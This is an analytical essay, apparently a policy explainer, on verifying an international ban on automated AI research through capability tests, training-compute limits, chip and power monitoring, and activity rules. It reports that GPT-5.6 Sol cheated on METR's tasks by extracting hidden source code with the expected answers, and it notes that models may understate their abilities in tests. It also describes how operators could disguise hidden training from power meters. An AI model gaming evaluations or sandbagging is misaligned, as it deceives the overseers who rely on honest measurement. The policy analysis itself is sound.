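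Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on which of its own wordings one applies. The pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate. With 80% of the increase attributed to AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of the "AI-attributable 2×" in the system card. The policy is less demanding, requiring an observed or expected doubling of which automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part, and 1.9 is very close to that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis against its policy within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*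 (2026).

If a treaty had set the limit at 2, the confidence interval would have supported an accusation as well as a denial. The baseline is also debatable. METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Outsiders can't easily resolve the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

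These reviews were not treaty inspections. In September METR (2026) stated that its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Under these policies each company decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, and no state would let a rival make that decision about itself.

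### One model, several scores

A treaty could avoid the argument over acceleration by using only the capability test. But the two best-documented attempts to measure a model's capabilities in 2026 produced numbers that differed enormously for the same model.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and recording how consistently it completes each one. An inspector might well want such a measure, since automated research consists largely of long, unsupervised tasks.

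In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts. When METR counted them as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. When it discarded them, it lost all its data on several of the longest tasks and got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time human work.

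If a treaty prohibited models with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under one scoring rule and violate the treaty under the other two. Each rule is defensible. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it could have worked it out, so it seems wrong to count that as a success. But counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which the test didn't show either.

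METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. This reasoning is a sensible way to advise the public, but it would be a weak basis for one state to accuse another, particularly since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on its private information.

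The other measurement came in September from ARC Prize, which runs tests of general reasoning. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what information the model retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and retains only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

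| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with this set to none than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run cost $26,098. Many news reports, including TNW's own early coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

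ARC-AGI-3 does not measure AI research, and ARC Prize says it is still exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement. But the result shows how much a score can depend on elicitation, the tester's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. ARC Prize has good reason to publish both numbers. A researcher comparing companies needs the same harness for all of them, while an inspector needs the highest score, because a company that wanted to automate research would use its best tools.

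The missile regime deals with a similar problem by counting a rocket's range on its best trajectory and disregarding operating restrictions. An AI treaty could likewise count the highest score that anyone obtains with any harness. But engineers can calculate a rocket's best trajectory from its fuel, mass and engines, whereas nobody can calculate the best harness for a model. A high score can prove that a model is over the limit, but a low one may mean only that the tester did not find the right setup.

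Developers can underestimate their own models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low results puzzled the company until it tried a harness that retained the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Neither company had a reason to want a low score, but a developer under a treaty would, and either the developer or the model may understate the model's ability in tests.

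Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors, who used to check whether a prohibited substance was present, would now have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older inspection procedures never required. They add that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the procedures would need continual revision. The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, have largely lasted since 1997.

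Inspectors would also need extensive access. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification in *Trust but Quantify*, and found that agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons. They see this as some support for capability-based AI rules, which they consider most feasible with light verification, such as reporting and agreed triggers for compliance checks. Light verification would work poorly for a ban on automated research. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% came from software the developer had designed, so an inspector who relied on the developer's reports would learn only the score the developer chose to report.

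### Finding out too late

Even a perfect test can detect a capability only after the model has it. On the first day of the 90-day run, the research company's model can do nothing. At some point in pretraining, or more likely in post-training, it becomes able to carry a research project from idea to result. The model breaches the ban at the same moment it becomes dangerous, so by the time a test detects the breach, the ban has already failed to prevent such a model from being built.

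The delay is tolerable for missiles because a state that tests a prototype with too long a range still needs a factory, and usually years, to build an arsenal, which gives its rivals time to respond. But a company with a finished model can copy the file and run thousands of copies on chips it already has. It could also hide a copy before inspectors order it to delete the original.

METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of the delay under favorable conditions. Much of the evidence for the acceleration came from three unreleased models, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4. Training on Model 2 ended in July, and on the other two between August and October. METR worked inside the company, by invitation, from August 12 to October 29. The public learned the result on November 5, about four months after Model 2 was complete. An earlier estimate, in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku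 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included the new models. Inspectors who tested models only on release would have been even further behind.

A model can also gain abilities after training. About a month after announcing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tripled the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. If the treaty's limit had been between the old and new scores, this software change would have made a legal model illegal, with no training run for anyone to detect.

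Supporters of capability-based rules reply that inspectors could test a model during training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and inspectors could test one every ten days. Nine checkpoints from the 90-day run might show steady improvement and allow inspectors to stop the run before the model reaches the limit. Forecasts could also help before training begins, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable.

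This would give some warning, particularly where abilities improve gradually. But a checkpoint from pretraining is a base model, which has not yet been trained to carry out long tasks. Inspectors who tested it as is would underestimate what it could do after post-training. For a better estimate, they would have to post-train each checkpoint themselves, perhaps less skillfully than the company, and then work on elicitation.

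Forecasts of AI capabilities have a mixed record. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it could not predict such a margin with confidence using its techniques, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly. Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected that AI would still need more moves than people to solve the games. In OpenAI's harness, the company's Astra model needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. On the standard harness, the best score for OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. OpenAI announced these two flagships less than three months apart.

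The closest case is the acceleration of AI research. METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup at Anthropic, according to thezvi, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR now sees no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because it changed its mind several times during the study. These forecasters follow the subject closely. Treaty inspectors would face the added difficulty that the company whose progress they were forecasting might prefer them to be wrong.

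Negotiators could respond by setting the limit well below the dangerous capability, as the missile regime does. A rocket that flies 300 km has far less range than an intercontinental missile, so when a state builds one, its neighbors get some warning. For AI, a treaty might prohibit models that can complete a week of research unaided, rather than waiting for one that can run the whole laboratory. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder precautions.

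A lower limit gives more time and makes a mistaken test result less dangerous. It also prohibits more of what people want to buy, because an assistant that can work alone for a week would be valuable to almost any software company. If the limit were 40 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could be anywhere from 11 to 270 hours, the inspectors would have to decide whether to act on the lowest estimate or the highest.

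## The case for prohibiting training above a set scale

Inspectors could verify a limit on computation by adding up the operations in a training run and comparing the total with the number in the treaty. They would not have to test the model.

Inspectors can check a limit on training scale without predicting what the model will be able to do, because most of what they need to know is outside the model. They can count chips as they arrive at a data center, months before training starts, and can compare the company's figures with its logs and power use.

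A scale-based rule also applies while there is still time to act. In each of the example buildings, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, both companies would break the rule on day 29 of 90, with two-thirds of pretraining left. A capability test that day could examine only an unfinished base model.

The company behind the research run would gain nothing by claiming to train a coding assistant, since the same limit applies to both. The company that really is training a coding assistant would have to stop too. Supporters of the rule accept this partly because the two companies would own the same model at the end of pretraining.

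### One limit for weapons tests and peaceful explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem with nuclear tests in the 1970s. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries had conducted many larger tests in the previous decade, according to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House document from 1976, so the limit ruled out tests of a kind they had been conducting.

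But the United States and the Soviet Union had also experimented with nuclear explosions for engineering. Soviet engineers had used them to create a reservoir and to seal burning gas wells. If the limit had covered only weapons tests, either country could have exploded a large warhead away from its test sites and claimed it was digging a canal. Examining the device would not have shown whether the claim was true. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*, a history of the negotiations, explains that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a nuclear weapon and that of a peaceful nuclear explosive.

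The negotiators therefore wrote a second treaty, signed in May 1976, covering all nuclear explosions outside the weapons test sites. It set the same limit of 150 kilotons for any single explosion, so that a country could not exceed the limit by calling an explosion peaceful.

The *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty* sets a limit of 150 kilotons, with one exception for engineers who might need to fire a row of charges to dig a canal. A group of explosions may exceed 150 kilotons in total, but only if the other side can identify each explosion and determine its yield. An AI agreement could make a similar exception for a large training run that inspectors can follow from start to finish.

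A numerical limit did not prevent accusations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration declared several Soviet tests "likely" violations, based on seismic readings taken far away. American officials put the uncertainty at roughly a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. Many seismologists thought the administration had overestimated the Soviet yields, because the hard rock under the main Soviet site transmits shock waves better than the rock in Nevada.

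The United States and the Soviet Union could settle their dispute over the size of nuclear tests by measuring explosions, but no instrument could have settled the argument over what Iran had "designed" its missiles to do. In 1988 each government recorded an explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments, and the two then negotiated new verification rules. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty both entered into force on December 11, 1990, more than 16 years after the first was signed. The Arms Control Association lists the verification methods for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as seismic monitoring, on-site inspections and hydrodynamic measurement, which tracks the shock wave through the ground close to the explosion.

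The precedent is also weaker because computation is only one ingredient of an AI model's ability, whereas yield is a large part of what makes a bomb dangerous. If developers learn to get more from each operation, a fixed limit on computation will allow more capable models, a problem that limits set in kilotons did not have.

### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal for a scale-based rule is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses that need further study.

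The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These limits are low. Both example runs would cross the upper limit after about seven hours, and even the modest *EngGPT2*, which used 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in pretraining, would have needed approval.

Further training of an existing model has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop anyone from using a lot of computation to improve them.

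Before starting a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to provide an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on a list maintained by the coalition's technical body. That body could also ask for checkpoints during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behavior.

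The technical body could also make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medical technology, and some of these runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP. The draft thus uses scale to determine which runs are illegal or need a permit, capability as grounds for stopping a run that has a permit, and purpose as grounds for an exemption.

If a developer exceeded the limits without authorization, the coalition would presume that the developer was aiming at superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to prove only the number of operations, not the developer's purpose.

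Scher and colleagues use computation only as a proxy for a model's abilities, because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. They also anticipated some tricks for understating the count. Chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft counts the total operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

The draft requires states to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility within 120 days, to keep large runs out of unmonitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At 50% utilization in an 8-bit format, a cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner could do some small-scale training in private, but an illegal run would take too long to be attractive.

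### How inspectors would account for the chips

Suppose the company behind the research run tells inspectors that it will use its 100,000 chips for 90 days to answer customers' questions with an existing model. To find out whether the company is hiding a large training run in that work, Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors account for the chips' time.

Inspectors begin by counting the chips, and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They can ignore hardware that could not contribute to a large training run, such as ordinary office computers. They have to be careful about ignoring small data centers, because a government could cheat by spreading one run across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

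The company then keeps a register of what every chip does. Over 90 days, this has to cover:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours

Inspectors choose some of the entries and rerun the work on computers that both sides trust. If the company says that a group of chips answered certain questions with a certain model, the rerun should give matching results. Finally, the inspectors work out how much training the company could have done in the hours they could not confirm.

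At the speed and utilization in the example, one chip-hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. If inspectors confirm 95% of the register, 10.8 million chip-hours remain unconfirmed, enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below a limit of 10^26 FLOP but more than 15 times the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the chip-hours. With a limit of 10^26, they could leave almost a third unexplained, provided the company had no unexplained hours at other sites or in other months to add to these.

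The same is true of chips that a state never declares. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. Under the draft's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. A strict limit gives more protection against dangerous models, but it also makes a small hidden cluster matter much more.

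Inspectors could also make large training runs physically difficult. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's weights, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers, but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the restrictions, but not to see the company's code.

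Some verification could start now, because inspectors can count chips, install cameras and interview staff without new technology. But Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied first needed years of research and development. Repeating a company's work to check it requires a data center that both governments trust not to leak secrets, and nobody has built one. A secure processor that monitors each chip might take up to two years to design and test before anyone could fit it to existing hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly concludes that, without substantial progress, cheats could probably get around monitoring devices both on the chips and beside them.

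Inspections of data centers may depend on these devices too. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think inspectors looking for unauthorized training would probably need chips that log their own activity, because inspectors touring a data center could see how big it is but not what computations it had run.

Under MIRI's draft, if inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This crude fallback would work today, but it would be expensive for a company that had done nothing wrong.

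### What a power meter can add

Measuring power use looks like a simpler way to count operations, since every operation takes energy and an inspector can attach a meter outside the company's control. Wasil and colleagues expected such readings to give a reasonable estimate of a facility's total FLOP, though perhaps one too coarse to catch smaller violations.

Later measurements were discouraging. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined how much extra work an operator could hide while keeping its power reading plausible. The energy an operation uses varies with the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even their values. An operator can therefore do its declared work in the way that uses the least energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, while the meter shows a total that an honest operator might have used.

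Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work as a percentage of the most work the machine could have done in the declared number format. In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, a deliberately disguised schedule hid at least 41%. The theoretical worst case was 116%, above 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. The worst case fell to 5.9% if inspectors could repeat the declared work under known operating conditions and every other restriction the researchers considered was in place.

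At full speed, each example building could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the same percentages applied to a building, 41% would be about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to hide the entire research run. The lower figure, 5.9%, would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within a limit of 10^26 but 46 times the limit in MIRI's draft. The percentages come from tests of one type of chip, and a whole data center may behave differently. They are still a good reason not to rely on the electricity meter alone.

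Power meters do better at an easier task, detecting whether training is happening at all. In a large run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and found that a fairly ordinary meter could pick out nearly all training that the operator did not try to disguise. Disguising it well made the training much less efficient. But other work with a similar cycle would also set off the meter, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center.

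In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) could usually distinguish training from other work using a probe around the power cable of a real H200 chip, though they tested only one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of the same type of chip while it did permitted work, then set an alarm for anything that looked different. The alarm caught all 188 short bursts of training that he had hidden among ordinary use, with a typical delay of three seconds.

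The method depends on an uncontaminated recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added training to the sample that set the alarm's sensitivity, so that it made up about 5% of the sample, the monitor entirely missed one kind of disguised training. It also raised no false alarms, so the inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

A working alarm would make the accounting easier, because inspectors could concentrate on the hours when chips were training. They would still have to find out how much training took place.

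### Thresholds already in law

Legislators in Europe and the United States have already adopted thresholds based on computation. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, all set them. An American executive order of 2023 also required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

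| Law | Training computation | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish information about the model, report critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish safety information, report safety incidents |

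None of these laws prohibits a run because of its size. The threshold determines which developers have extra duties, and under the EU law a developer can argue that its model should be exempt. A mistake in the threshold therefore does less harm than it would in a treaty. If the threshold is too low, a harmless developer has some paperwork to do, but it can still train its model.

The California and EU laws offer negotiators some useful drafting. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute, so a company can't stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to post-training. Its lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated and told a state agency to review the definitions every year. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law.

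### Whether computation still tracks ability

Limiting training computation is a reasonable way to limit capability only while the two rise together, and OpenAI's GPT-5 is a prominent exception. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. A limit set between the two amounts would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was clearly more capable.

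OpenAI does not publish its totals, so this is an estimate. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to apply extra reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model than to pretrain a larger one. Epoch expected later models to use more computation again as OpenAI acquired more chips and expanded its use of reinforcement learning. More computation still helps, but inspectors can't safely assume that the smaller of two runs produced the less capable model.

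Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count, because chips do much the same work when a model attempts training tasks as when it answers customers. A company could generate the attempts on chips it had declared for customer service, then send them as text to a smaller group of chips that adjusts the weights. Slow connections between groups would hinder this less than pretraining, because they still let text through. Inspectors who re-ran samples from the register might notice that the questions had not come from customers.

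Computation during use can also improve a finished model's answers. It doesn't change the weights, so it is not training under MIRI's draft or any ordinary definition. OpenAI tripled a model's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two settings, which would have added nothing to the count of training computation. A state could stay within a limit on training and use its spare chips to run the permitted model for longer. But it would need the extra computation every time it wanted the extra ability, whereas training for that ability is done once.

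The larger problem is that developers keep finding ways to do the same training with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and published estimates of its speed differ widely because they measure different things.

The lowest common estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Aaron Scher, lead author on MIRI's draft, and his colleagues take this figure from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, who studied how much computation language models needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the results of many tests into a single scale of ability and estimated a factor of about 6. Scher has tentatively suggested a factor of 16 to 60 for what he calls catch-up progress, the yearly fall in computation needed for an ability that some earlier model already has.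 A faster rate is not surprising here, because developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP today to train a model that can automate AI research. Nobody knows the real number, but the arithmetic is the same for any starting point:

computation needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ (yearly factor)^t

| Yearly factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
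|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If the treaty's limit stayed at 10^26, after three years a company could train the dangerous model with about 4% of its legal allowance at the slowest rate of progress, and with less than 0.5% if training efficiency improved 6-fold a year. At 60-fold a year, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could train it in about eight hours.

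That last figure is probably too high. If a treaty stopped the largest runs, there would be no new, stronger models to learn from, which would make catching up harder. But even at the two lower rates, a fixed limit would be nearly useless within a few years.

### Lowering the limit, or starting low

Supporters of scale-based rules can reply that the limit should fall as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the limit would fall by the same factor, from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years.

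This preserves the protection by prohibiting more and more ordinary work. A company that trains a large translation model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the limit for the first two years and break it in the third, with the same code and chips. If the coalition assumed a factor of 6 a year to be safe, the company would be over the limit after two years. It might be able to get the same translations from a smaller run by using the better methods, but only if they were on the approved list.

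A schedule also works only if progress is steady. According to the 2024 paper that Scher and colleagues rely on, the invention of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Inspectors might learn of another such invention only after someone had used it.

The alternative is to start with a wide margin, as MIRI's draft does with its limit of 10^24. If the dangerous level is 10^26 today, the margin is a factor of 100. It would last a little over four years if that level fell by a factor of 3 each year, about two and a half years at a factor of 6, and just over one year at a factor of 60. But any new general model as large as those 50 to 100 existing ones would be illegal from the first day.

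Scher and colleagues combine the margin with a power to change the limit. The head of the technical body could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's governing council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and either could block the change. So if one of them disagreed about how fast methods were improving, the old limit would remain while the computation needed for a dangerous model kept falling. Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction into the treaty and require both countries to agree before suspending it, though a country with a large AI industry might be less willing to sign.

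Inspectors would also have to monitor smaller clusters. If training became three times as efficient each year, the equivalent of 16 H100s would be about 0.6 of one after three years, and the rule would eventually cover home computers. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

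## The case for restricting an activity

A ban on research into more efficient training applies to the work people and their machines do, whereas a limit on computation applies to a training run. Some researchers think states should rely mainly on such bans, because a company can hide the purpose of a run, a test may reveal a model's ability too late, and a limit on computation becomes outdated. Automated AI research takes place in a particular company over weeks or months, so an inspector might be able to detect it while it is happening.

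Suppose that after the 90 days the research company has its model develop a successor without its scientists. An activity-based rule would stop this but leave the coding company free to rent its own model to programmers. If the coding company also had its model develop a successor without its scientists a year later, the rule would stop that too, whatever the company had declared at the start.

### Technologies that escape arms control

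Political science offers some support for this approach. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties, distinguishability and integration, to explain why states have agreed to limit some technologies with both military and civilian uses but not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian ends. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, how states deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that no freighter needs, but military and civilian drones can look the same. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to catch cheating.

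Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it affects how much monitoring reveals. An inspector at a nuclear reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory might learn trade secrets and the weak points of many drones that the agreement doesn't cover.

Each property can be high or low, which gives four combinations:

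| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often do without them. Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate close inspection. Nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone," where agreements usually fail. Cyber weapons, modern drones, space technology since 1970 |

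Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 cases. Sixteen of these are easy to distinguish and widely used. States reached agreements on many of the sixteen, often without inspections. For example, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleship tonnage, and governments relied on their own spies to check compliance.

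Only five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. They also feared that inspections would expose other military and commercial secrets. The two countries did sign a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979, while the satellite talks were stalling, which suggests that bad relations don't fully explain why those talks failed.

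Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any signs that a system is for military use will probably be deep in its code, and AI is likely to spread through both the armed forces and the economy.

This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied. They also left out components and production equipment, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. They would have rated both as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no treaty limits either, so including them would have made the theory look better. They excluded them partly for that reason, because states had little to gain from limiting them anyway. The evidence for the dead zone is therefore five cases, which Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves, and they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree.

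Their theory is about distinguishing military from civilian uses, but it also fits the two example companies fairly well. The companies use the same chips, follow the same development path for 90 days, and could each switch to the other's business in days. Only deployment differs, since one company's model serves customers and the other's is used to develop its own successor. If that is the one visible difference, a rule about deployment is more likely to work than a rule about training.

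Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to manage behavior and watch for its effects than to limit what anyone develops or owns. In April 2022, for example, the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in missile tests. Radar can track the debris from such a test, so checking compliance doesn't require inspecting the missile.

Unlike the destruction of a satellite, automated AI research leaves no debris for other states to observe. The agents write code and run experiments inside the same data centers that serve customers, so inspectors would still need access, and a rule restricting the activity would keep some of the problems it was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that under a rule on behavior, states can respond to a violation only after it has done its damage. They think this may be tolerable, and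 it probably is when the damage is one destroyed satellite. For automated research, it depends on how long the research takes to give one state a decisive lead.

### Recursion as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja call intelligence recursion "a specific activity worth deterring." Their example is a huge fleet of AIs that engineers the next generation of AI with full autonomy. The example doesn't include a purpose, so a government that ran such a fleet in the hope of curing cancer would still be engaged in intelligence recursion. A company that only planned to run one would not be doing so yet.

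David Abecassis of MIRI objected that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage. If that is wrong, they say, the same inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider margin.

METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and publishing it took about another week. If a recursion lasts "months to years", inspectors may have time for only one such study. They could do several in two years, but in three months they would finish the first at about the time the recursion ended, and their governments would still have to decide what to do. Permanent monitoring would be faster, but the two states would have to set it up before the recursion began.

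Other critics complained that the scheme had no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is one, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Rivals could clarify the line through continuing talks or, if talks failed, through early and limited sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague to be useful.

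This is a fair answer for deterrence, though the power grid is weak evidence because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. It works less well for a treaty. Courts decide what "reasonable" means case by case, and the losing side has to accept the ruling, but no court has that authority over the United States and China. If an inspector reported 5,000 agents at work with 20 engineers watching, the two governments would probably interpret the report differently unless they had agreed beforehand on what counts as full autonomy.

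### Measuring who does the research

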